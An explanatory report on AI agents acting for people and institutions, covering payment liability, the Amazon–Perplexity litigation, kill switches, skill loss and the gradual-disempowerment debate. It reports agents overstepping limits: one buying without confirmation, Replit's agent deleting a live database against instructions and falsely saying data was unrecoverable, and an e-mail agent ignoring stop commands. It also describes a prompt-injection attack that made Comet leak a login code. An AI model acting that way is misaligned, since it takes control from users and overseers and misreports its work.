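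In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol and a feature that let American ChatGPT users buy from some sellers during a chat. Users confirmed each order, and the seller received a payment token that worked only for that seller and up to a maximum amount. OpenAI scaled the feature back in March 2026 and let sellers use their own checkouts instead. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Agents using it sign their requests so that shops can distinguish them from other bots.

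These schemes can limit how much an agent spends and record what its user allowed, but they do not test whether a purchase serves the user's purpose. An intent mandate for "car insurance, under £600" would show that Priya's permission covered policy A, which could weaken her case if she disputed the payment.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

The answer depends mainly on whether the user authorised the payment, and the law on this predates AI agents. The table shows how existing UK rules would probably apply to Priya.

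| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used her card details without the agent | The bank, apart from up to £35 in some cases, unless she was grossly negligent or dishonest |
| The agent paid £640, above her limit | Unclear: she can argue that she never consented to this payment, and the bank that she authorised the agent |
| The agent bought policy A within her limit | Priya, unless she cancels in time or has a claim against the agent's provider |
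| The insurer misdescribed the policy | The insurer, and possibly the credit card company as well |

The case in the third row is the hardest for users. The bank made a payment Priya had authorised, and the insurer delivered the policy it had advertised. She can then turn only to the company that provided the agent, whose terms may limit what it owes her.

US rules raise a similar difficulty. If a consumer gives a debit card or code to another person, federal law generally treats that person's payments as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. This rule concerns people, and how it applies to software is unsettled. Users also have little chance of avoiding contracts their software makes, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed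 the terms.

One approach would make the agent's provider pay when the agent exceeds its mandate, since only the provider can fix the fault. Providers might respond by asking users for approval more often, which would make the agents less convenient. The rule would not cover policy A unless the law treated an obviously unsuitable purchase as a fault.

### Agents that acted against their users' wishes

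In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to look for cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart without asking him to confirm, and they arrived at a total cost of $31.43, including fees and a tip. OpenAI said that Operator should have asked for confirmation and that it would improve the safeguard.

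The second case involved an agent made by Replit, which provides tools for writing software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an application, told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent then deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

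Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, described the third case in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer, to suggest which e-mails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and by her account it lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting e-mails and continued after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop. She ran to the computer and shut the agent down.

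All three users had given a clear instruction, but only in words, and the agent was still technically able to buy or delete. A card with no credit, a copy of the database or read-only access to the mailbox would have stopped the action even if the agent lost or misread the instruction. Citigroup's hard blocks worked for the same reason. In 2026, AI developers also reported that their own agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do.

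Such accounts cannot show how often agents go wrong, because people rarely publicise tasks that finish normally. But they suggest that recovery depends on where the action took effect. Lemkin could restore a database because a backup existed, while Fowler's money had gone to a shop and a delivery driver.

An agent may also follow instructions from someone other than its user. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, hid commands in a Reddit post and asked the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page. The assistant followed the hidden commands and revealed the user's e-mail address and a login code. Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page in the same form.

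### Willingness and use

Surveys of people's willingness to delegate are a poor measure of how much they actually delegate. The FCA commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 UK bank customers in April 2026 for the Mills Review. One in five said they would be likely to use AI that could act autonomously within preset goals, which the FCA equates to 11 million adults. Mills reports that demand was strongest for complex or high-stakes choices such as debt advice, pensions and investments. About 26 per cent said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few knew that they would have no formal way to complain or seek compensation.

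The respondents were judging examples of what AI might soon do and had not handed over any money. People may be less willing to delegate once an agent asks for access to their pension, or more willing after it has handled a few small bills well. The high interest in debt advice could reflect confidence in AI, or the cost and embarrassment of asking a person. Mills notes that only 9 per cent of consumers use traditional financial advice.

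Voice shopping shows how large the gap between intentions and purchases can be. In 2018 the technology news site The Information reported that only about 2 per cent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90 per cent of those who tried it did not do so again. Amazon disputed the figures. Visa, which handles more than 200 billion payments a year, said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases initiated by AI agents. That figure counts actual purchases, but it came from an early stage of testing and is a poor guide to use a year later.

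The most detailed usage data come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used the company's AI model, Claude, in late 2025 and early 2026. It used data from Claude Code, a coding agent whose sessions Anthropic could follow from start to finish, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude.

| Measure | Result |
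|---|---|
| Time Claude Code worked before stopping, median | About 45 seconds |
| Same measure, longest one in 1,000 turns | Rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes in about three months |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, new users | About 20% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, after 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Turns that users interrupted, new users | 5% |
| Turns that users interrupted, experienced users | About 9% |
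| Customers' agent actions with some human involvement | 73% |
| Customers' agent actions that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so users who switch to automatic approval move from approving actions to observing them. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that these users still monitor the agent and intervene when necessary. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this interpretation. In about a third of cases users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17 per cent they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent because they already had enough help. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, so their habits do not prove that experience changes how people behave.

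People were involved in 87 per cent of the simplest actions but only 67 per cent of the most complex ones, probably in part because complex tasks have too many steps to approve one by one. The agent partly offset this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

In the sample, 0.8 per cent of actions, or about 8,000, were irreversible. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If each task took 50 actions and each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a third of tasks would include at least one. The real proportion is probably lower, because irreversible actions, such as sending e-mails to customers, tend to cluster in certain tasks.

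Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking them by hand. The company also could not see whether a customer's employees reviewed the results later, or whether financial trades that Claude ordered took place. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. Programmers can usually test code and restore an earlier version, so their habits may not carry over to insurance or pensions. Models have also improved considerably since the study, which could have made users more willing to let them work alone.

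### Amazon against Perplexity

A user's permission may not be enough if a website's operator refuses to deal with the agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and it sued the company in November 2025. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to have the assistant identify itself. If the assistant had done so, Amazon could have blocked it.

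In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from making purchases in Amazon's store, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order within days and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under a US anti-hacking law. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon argued that Perplexity therefore directs the assistant and is responsible for the access. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address automatically, and said it had no intent apart from the user's.

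Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, held for the court that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. He reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and that the law applies to a person or company, not to software. He also warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. Amazon had relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook with its users' permission but against Facebook's wishes. Smith replied that the judges in that case had assumed, without examining the question, that the company accessed Facebook.

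The decision protects a user's freedom to choose an agent, but its reasoning also treats the user as the one who acts. It does not settle who pays for an agent's mistakes, since Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including claims for harm. He also said the result might differ if Perplexity exercised more control over the assistant, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

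Both companies have a commercial interest in who ranks the products. Perplexity said Amazon objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* in The Indian Express. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method for customers. Smith found the evidence of harm to Amazon weak. Either company's ranking could work against the shopper, but comparing prices on another site gives the shopper some protection from both.

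The appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from the assistant. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted as customers.

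Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage. Constantin also reports that Amazon compares Muse to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair, since a shop has to handle the returns and complaints that follow a bad order. It is weaker when the shop sells its own shopping agent, as Amazon does, because the shop can then use its terms to exclude competitors.

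In the latest ruling, a California federal judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. If Amazon proves that Perplexity's own computers reached its store when shoppers used the assistant on those devices, the August reasoning may not protect Perplexity. For now, under the hacking law, a shopper can authorize an agent to buy from Amazon, but Amazon can still refuse the agent access.

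## Whether delegated decisions can be taken back

Someone who lets an AI agent renew her insurance can revoke its access to her payment card in a few seconds and renew the policy herself, as she did the year before. A bank or an airline usually has the same formal right to withdraw a delegation, but after twenty years of automation it may no longer have the staff, skills or spare systems to operate without the software.

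### Stopping, replacing and returning the work

An institution that has delegated decisions to an automated system, such as a bank with a card fraud model, can withdraw the delegation by stopping the system, replacing it with another or returning the work to people.

| Kind of withdrawal | What the bank does | What it needs beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Switches the model off | A rule for payments that nobody has checked | More fraud, or blocked customers |
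| Replacing | Moves to fixed rules or another company's model | A tested alternative and the data to run it | Time, and errors during the move |
| Returning | Has analysts check payments | Trained staff and enough of them | Wages and delay |

The cost of switching off a fraud model depends on what the bank then does with payments. The bank in the earlier example handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model stops 900 of those. If the bank switches the model off and lets every payment through, the extra fraud costs it £180,000 a day at £200 each, and probably more once criminals notice. If it blocks every payment instead, 999,000 honest ones fail, which costs the bank about £5 million a day at £5 each.

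Replacing one system with another can also go badly. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers from computers run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. Many customers could not use their accounts, and TSB did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined it £48.65 million. TSB had planned the move for years and was only exchanging one set of banking software for another.

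### A kill switch that also stops payments

According to the February 2026 minutes of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, some members questioned whether a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for example by shutting off a system but also impeding payments across the financial system. The minutes do not name these members or describe an actual incident, and they state that members' views do not indicate future policy.

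Stopping a faulty AI agent at one bank could leave other banks short of money, because banks often use incoming money to make their own payments. Suppose bank A expects £50 million from bank B at eleven and must pay £50 million to bank C at noon. If bank B stops a faulty agent that also releases its outgoing payments, bank A may have to borrow or pay late. Bank C may then be short as well, although neither A nor C uses the agent.

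A narrower switch would avoid some of this harm. It could stop the agent from creating new payments while letting approved ones go through by another route. The bank would have to build and test that route in advance and would need a way to tell sound payments from those the faulty agent had approved.

In June, the AI Consortium heard a suggestion that consumer agents able to influence customers' behaviour on a large scale would need stronger controls, including a kill switch. A workshop also proposed that firms work out in advance what types of failure they might face, which signals would reveal them, how much evidence they need to diagnose them and which controls would contain them. Knight Capital's staff had no such plan in 2012 and removed the working code from seven servers when the fault was on the eighth.

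### What happens to skills over years

Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence on how automation affects skill, because researchers can test them in realistic simulators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

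A larger study found that handling skills fade too. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a study that followed the same pilots for years.

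The two results are compatible. Pilots may keep the basic movements for a long time but lose precision. They may lose the ability to plan a flight without the computer even sooner. An institution deciding whether it can take back a delegated decision may therefore test the wrong skill. An airline that checks only whether its pilots can hold a steady course could miss the weakness that Casner and colleagues found.

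Practice can slow the loss of skill. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Airlines pay for simulators and training because regulators require it and because a crash would be catastrophic. A bank has less reason to pay underwriters to stay in practice by assessing loans that software could approve for a few pence.

Bainbridge also noted in 1983 that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but the next generation would never have learned to. In lending, a new underwriter who sees only borderline applications gets little practice with clearly strong or weak ones, which she would have to judge if the bank switched off its model. There is little evidence on bank staff comparable to the pilot studies, so it is unclear how quickly their judgement fades or how long retraining would take.

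### Too much work for the staff available

Even highly skilled employees can't process the volumes that software handles. To spend one minute on each of its million daily payments, the bank would need about 2,400 analysts working seven-hour shifts, and it has 30. The bank could return a few thousand important payments to people, but it would need fixed rules or another model for the rest.

On 28 August 2023, staff at Britain's air traffic control service had to take over the processing of flight plans from a computer. The computer had received a plan containing two places with the same name, thousands of miles apart. It could not resolve the confusion and shut down, as its designers intended when it might otherwise give controllers unsafe information. The backup computer ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down. Staff could process only about 60 plans an hour by hand,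 compared with about 400 when the system was working. The failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers.

The replacement failed because it was identical to the original. The manual fallback kept aircraft safely apart, but only because the service allowed far fewer of them to fly. Other institutions may face the same choice between keeping a service safe and keeping it at its usual size.

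Staff shortages are easier to fix when the work is common and the firm acts quickly. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The staff union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised for its assessment. The Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025, after its chief executive said that its focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept its AI assistant, so it returned only part of the work to people.

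Both companies changed course within about a year of making their AI plans public, and many people can learn to answer customers' calls. Neither case shows that a bank could rebuild a department of fraud analysts or mortgage underwriters ten years after closing it.

### Shared suppliers

A firm that wants to replace its AI system may find that few other companies can supply one. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 342 financial firms which companies provided their foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other products run. OpenAI supplied 76 per cent of the firms, Google 57 per cent and Anthropic 35 per cent. More than 80 per cent of firms rented computing power and storage from the three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also develop AI models.

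These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many firms use several suppliers. The survey's counts imply that a firm using any foundation model uses nearly three of the ten listed providers on average. Having several suppliers doesn't necessarily make one easier to replace, because a bank may use one company's model to write software and another's to answer customers, and neither model can be assumed to do the other's job. The figures also don't show how much depends on each supplier. A bank could stop using a model that drafts e-mails far more easily than one that releases payments.

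The AI Consortium's June minutes report that a workshop found few alternative suppliers, especially for models and computing power. The finding relied on a survey of the members' own professional network, so it may not represent the whole industry. Members also suggested that renting a finished AI service over the internet can make a supplier harder to replace than running a model in-house does. A firm that leaves such a service may have to rebuild its data, instructions and records, which it could keep if it rented only the model.

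Replacing a supplier is harder still when many firms need to do it at once. Suppose one company supplies 50 banks and two others supply 25 each, each with room for 20 per cent more customers. If the largest supplier fails, the other two can take on ten of its banks, leaving 40 without a supplier. Even a good plan for changing supplier could therefore fail if many banks use it on the same day.

Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to prepare exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must be able to stop using these services without disrupting their business or their service to customers. Regulators may struggle to check whether such plans would work for the whole industry. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that only a fraction of the financial authorities it surveyed worldwide collected data on firms'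 dependence on outside AI suppliers, and nearly half had no plans to start within two years.

### The CrowdStrike failure and the Amazon outage

Two large technology failures showed what happens when firms lose their systems without warning. Both affected the computers and cloud services that automated decisions run on, though neither began in an AI model.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million machines had received it and crashed. Many could not start normally, so CrowdStrike could not repair them centrally, and technicians had to fix them one at a time, often in person.

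Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, but planning a whole network by hand was much harder. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered sooner. Delta had aircraft and crews, but it had trouble matching crews to flights because its crew-tracking system could not keep up with the changes. Delta put its losses at about $500 million and blamed CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied that Delta's own technology and decisions had slowed its recovery.

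Pilots' ability to fly an aircraft by hand does not help an airline schedule its crews. The airline has to know where its crews are, how long they have worked and which flights they may legally operate. Even if its pilots are well practised at manual flying, its schedulers may have no workable manual method for thousands of flights.

Customers of Capitec, a large South African bank, could not make some card payments until the bank restored its services later that day. The London stock exchange continued trading, but the service that publishes company announcements could not release news.

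The second failure began on 20 October 2025 in Amazon's cloud computing centres in Virginia and lasted about 15 hours. Amazon traced it to software that automatically updates the internet addresses of its services. Two parts of the software interfered with each other and left the address of an important database blank. The software could not repair the address, so engineers corrected it by hand. A later stage of the recovery took longer, partly because Amazon had no established procedure for the problem that arose then.

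In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their online accounts. United Airlines reported problems with its app and website, and Delta reported a small number of minor delays. Both airlines were disrupted much less than Delta had been in 2024, but that does not show that they had become more resilient, because the second failure affected different systems.

A planned withdrawal would be easier in that the firm could train staff and test alternatives for months, but harder in that it would have to work without the old system permanently. During both outages, firms could wait for the system to return.

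### Competitors who keep automating

A firm may be able to return decisions to people but decide that it can't afford to. The lender that assessed Daniel breaks even at a 10 per cent risk of default. If having a person assess each loan adds £100 to the cost, the break-even point falls to 7.5 per cent. Daniel's risk is 7.6 per cent, so the lender would have to charge him more or refuse him, unless the person's judgement improved its results enough to cover the added cost. A competitor that kept the software could still lend to him at the old price.

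A rule requiring every lender to have people make lending decisions would remove the competitor's advantage, but customers would bear some of the cost. It would also work poorly if borrowers could turn to lenders the rule didn't cover.

The firm that gives software the most freedom does not always beat its competitors. Knight Capital agreed to a takeover less than five months after its router failed, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis. The pressure to automate is strongest when savings are daily and failures are rare, or when someone else bears the consequences of failure.

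### Do algorithms already use people?

One argument holds that withdrawal is already close to impossible because people have become parts of a system that technology runs. Demetis and Lee, in *When humans using the IT artifact becomes IT using the human artifact*, a 2017 conference paper that they followed with a journal version in 2018, argue that people and technology have exchanged roles. They rely on systems theory, which studies how connected parts produce behaviour that none of them has alone. Their argument has four steps:

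1. Software makes many decisions that people used to make, and people increasingly just supply its inputs.
2. Programs react to one another and together produce results that their designers did not intend.
3. When technology fails, people usually respond with more technology, and many fields no longer have manual fallbacks.
4. People therefore mostly react to technology and keep it running, so it shapes and uses them as its tools.

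Trading and card payments support the claim that software makes decisions people used to make, but Demetis and Lee exaggerate how far this has gone. They write that algorithms conduct 85 per cent of currency trading without human intervention. The 2009 Federal Reserve study they cite examined one trading platform and counted trades with an algorithm on at least one side, so a person could have been on the other. Even a trade between two algorithms may carry out a person's decision to buy or sell.

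The claim about unintended results has better support. Demetis and Lee's main example is the crash of 2010, in which no program had malfunctioned. They also describe an academic book about flies whose price reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen found that one seller's program set its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, while the rival's program charged about 127 per cent of the first seller's price. Each full round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. The sellers took about ten days to notice, but then corrected the price easily.

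People often respond to a failure by adding more automation. After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic price bands for individual shares, and after the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo gave its cars more freedom to cross dark junctions. People have also fallen back on manual work, though it was slow or improvised. British air traffic staff entered flight plans by hand in 2023, and Amazon's engineers repaired a record that the automation could not.

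Whether technology "uses" people depends partly on what the word means. Waymo's software comes close when it requests advice from a remote assistant, because the advice is one input to a decision the software makes. But Waymo's managers designed this arrangement and can change it. The programs involved in the 2010 crash had no shared purpose for which they could have used anyone. The evidence can show that people have been reduced to a small role, but not that technology as a whole has purposes of its own.

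Demetis put the conclusion more strongly in The Conversation, writing that people's only remaining purpose is to reconfigure the algorithms when they fail. That is nearly true of a trader watching an execution algorithm, but the pension fund still decides to sell, the firm sets the limits and the regulator can close the market.

### Institutions that need people less

A second argument does not assume that technology has a purpose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

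The paper compares this future with states funded by oil revenue. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes can give less attention to their demands. Evidence from finance and transport supports the argument's six main claims to different degrees.

| Claim | Evidence from finance and transport | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large institutions broadly serve people now, but not automatically | Airlines became very safe under close regulation, while Wells Fargo froze customers' accounts for weeks although it had less harmful options | Supported |
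| People keep institutions on their side through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and because institutions depend on their work | Customers and regulators have changed firms' behaviour, but human staff have also discriminated against customers | Partly supported |
| If institutions depend less on human work, people lose influence over them | Bank customers lost the chance to persuade a branch manager, but gained legal rights to explanations and review | Mixed |
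| AI will pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Learning programs found ways to hold back competition in a simulated market | Supported only in simulations |
| Loss of influence in one institution weakens it in others | Boeing persuaded its regulator to let it leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals, but no AI was involved | Weakly supported |
| Together, these changes could leave people permanently powerless, even unable to meet their basic needs | Banks and transport companies still depend on people as customers, staff and voters | Cannot be tested |

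The most important disagreement is about how much protection people get from being needed as workers. Human staff can refuse an unjust order or make an exception for someone in trouble, but they can also use that freedom badly. Demetis and Lee repeat the writer Michael Lewis's account that some brokers stopped answering their phones during the 1987 crash to avoid customers' sell orders. Removing people from a decision can make an institution serve some people better. In the pandemic loan programme, Black-owned firms gained better access to credit when banks automated their processing.

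Kulveit and colleagues could accept this, because they are less concerned about any single decision than about what happens when almost no work requires humans. A driverless metro still serves its passengers because they pay fares, and most of them earn that money by working. If few people could earn a living, the metro's owner might put its electricity and land to other uses. Nobody can test this claim by studying finance and transport while the rest of the economy still runs on human labour.

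They also argue that firms and workers will invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would make the replacement more likely. The survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gives this limited support. In it, 24 per cent of financial firms expected a net reduction in jobs by 2030, but about 25 per cent expected widespread retraining without large job losses, and 10 per cent expected a net increase. A decline in skills is not inevitable, since aviation regulators have required pilots to practise skills that they rarely use.

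Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of human control before it becomes irreversible, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They would also consider compulsory human oversight, limits on AI's ownership of assets and taxes on the revenue it generates. They expect such limits to be mainly stopgaps, because firms and countries that ignore them could gain an advantage. Government payments might replace lost wages, but would make people more dependent on the state at a time when it needed them less. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of control.

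### Resistance and the power of companies

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out opposition and conflict. Jedlička argues that their account includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down. People interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes change its course. The result may be a series of reversals and disputes rather than a steady loss of influence.

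The cases in finance and transport give this objection considerable support. Authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, suspended Cruise's permits and halted stock markets. A union helped reverse the job cuts at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. But Jedlička's complaint is too broad, because Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and resist. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, but they say little about when resistance succeeds.

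Resistance to automated systems has succeeded mostly where people had an alternative. When authorities grounded the 737 MAX, airlines had fewer than 400 of them in a world fleet of more than 20,000 airliners. San Francisco still had taxis and buses when Cruise stopped running its robotaxis, and most investors could wait for a halted market to reopen. If a single type of aircraft carried half of all passengers, or robotaxis had replaced most taxi drivers, the same orders would be much more disruptive.

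David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but its harmful effects are then hard to predict. By the time they become clear, too much may depend on the technology to change it easily. Robotaxis are still at an early stage, so regulators can suspend them with little disruption to the public. Algorithmic trading and card payments are past that stage, and although authorities can change the rules for both, they could not return most of the work to people without shrinking the markets and payment services that depend on automation.

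Other critics think the debate about machines taking control distracts from the companies that own them. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI is concentrating economic and political power in a few firms. Much of the evidence fits this view. People decided that SCHUFA would keep its scoring method secret, that Cruise would not tell regulators its car had dragged a pedestrian, and that Waymo would refuse a school district's request to keep its cars off the streets while children were travelling.

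Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition limits even the choices of a company's managers. A chief executive who returned all of a bank's decisions to people might soon lose customers or be replaced. But this pressure is weaker when a company dominates its market or when regulators require all its competitors to do the same.

The Amazon outage fits both views to some extent. Amazon's software failed in a way its engineers had not foreseen, but they switched off the faulty automation worldwide until they could correct it. They could take back control because they owned the system and still knew how to do its work. Lloyds, which rented services from Amazon, could only wait for the engineers to finish.
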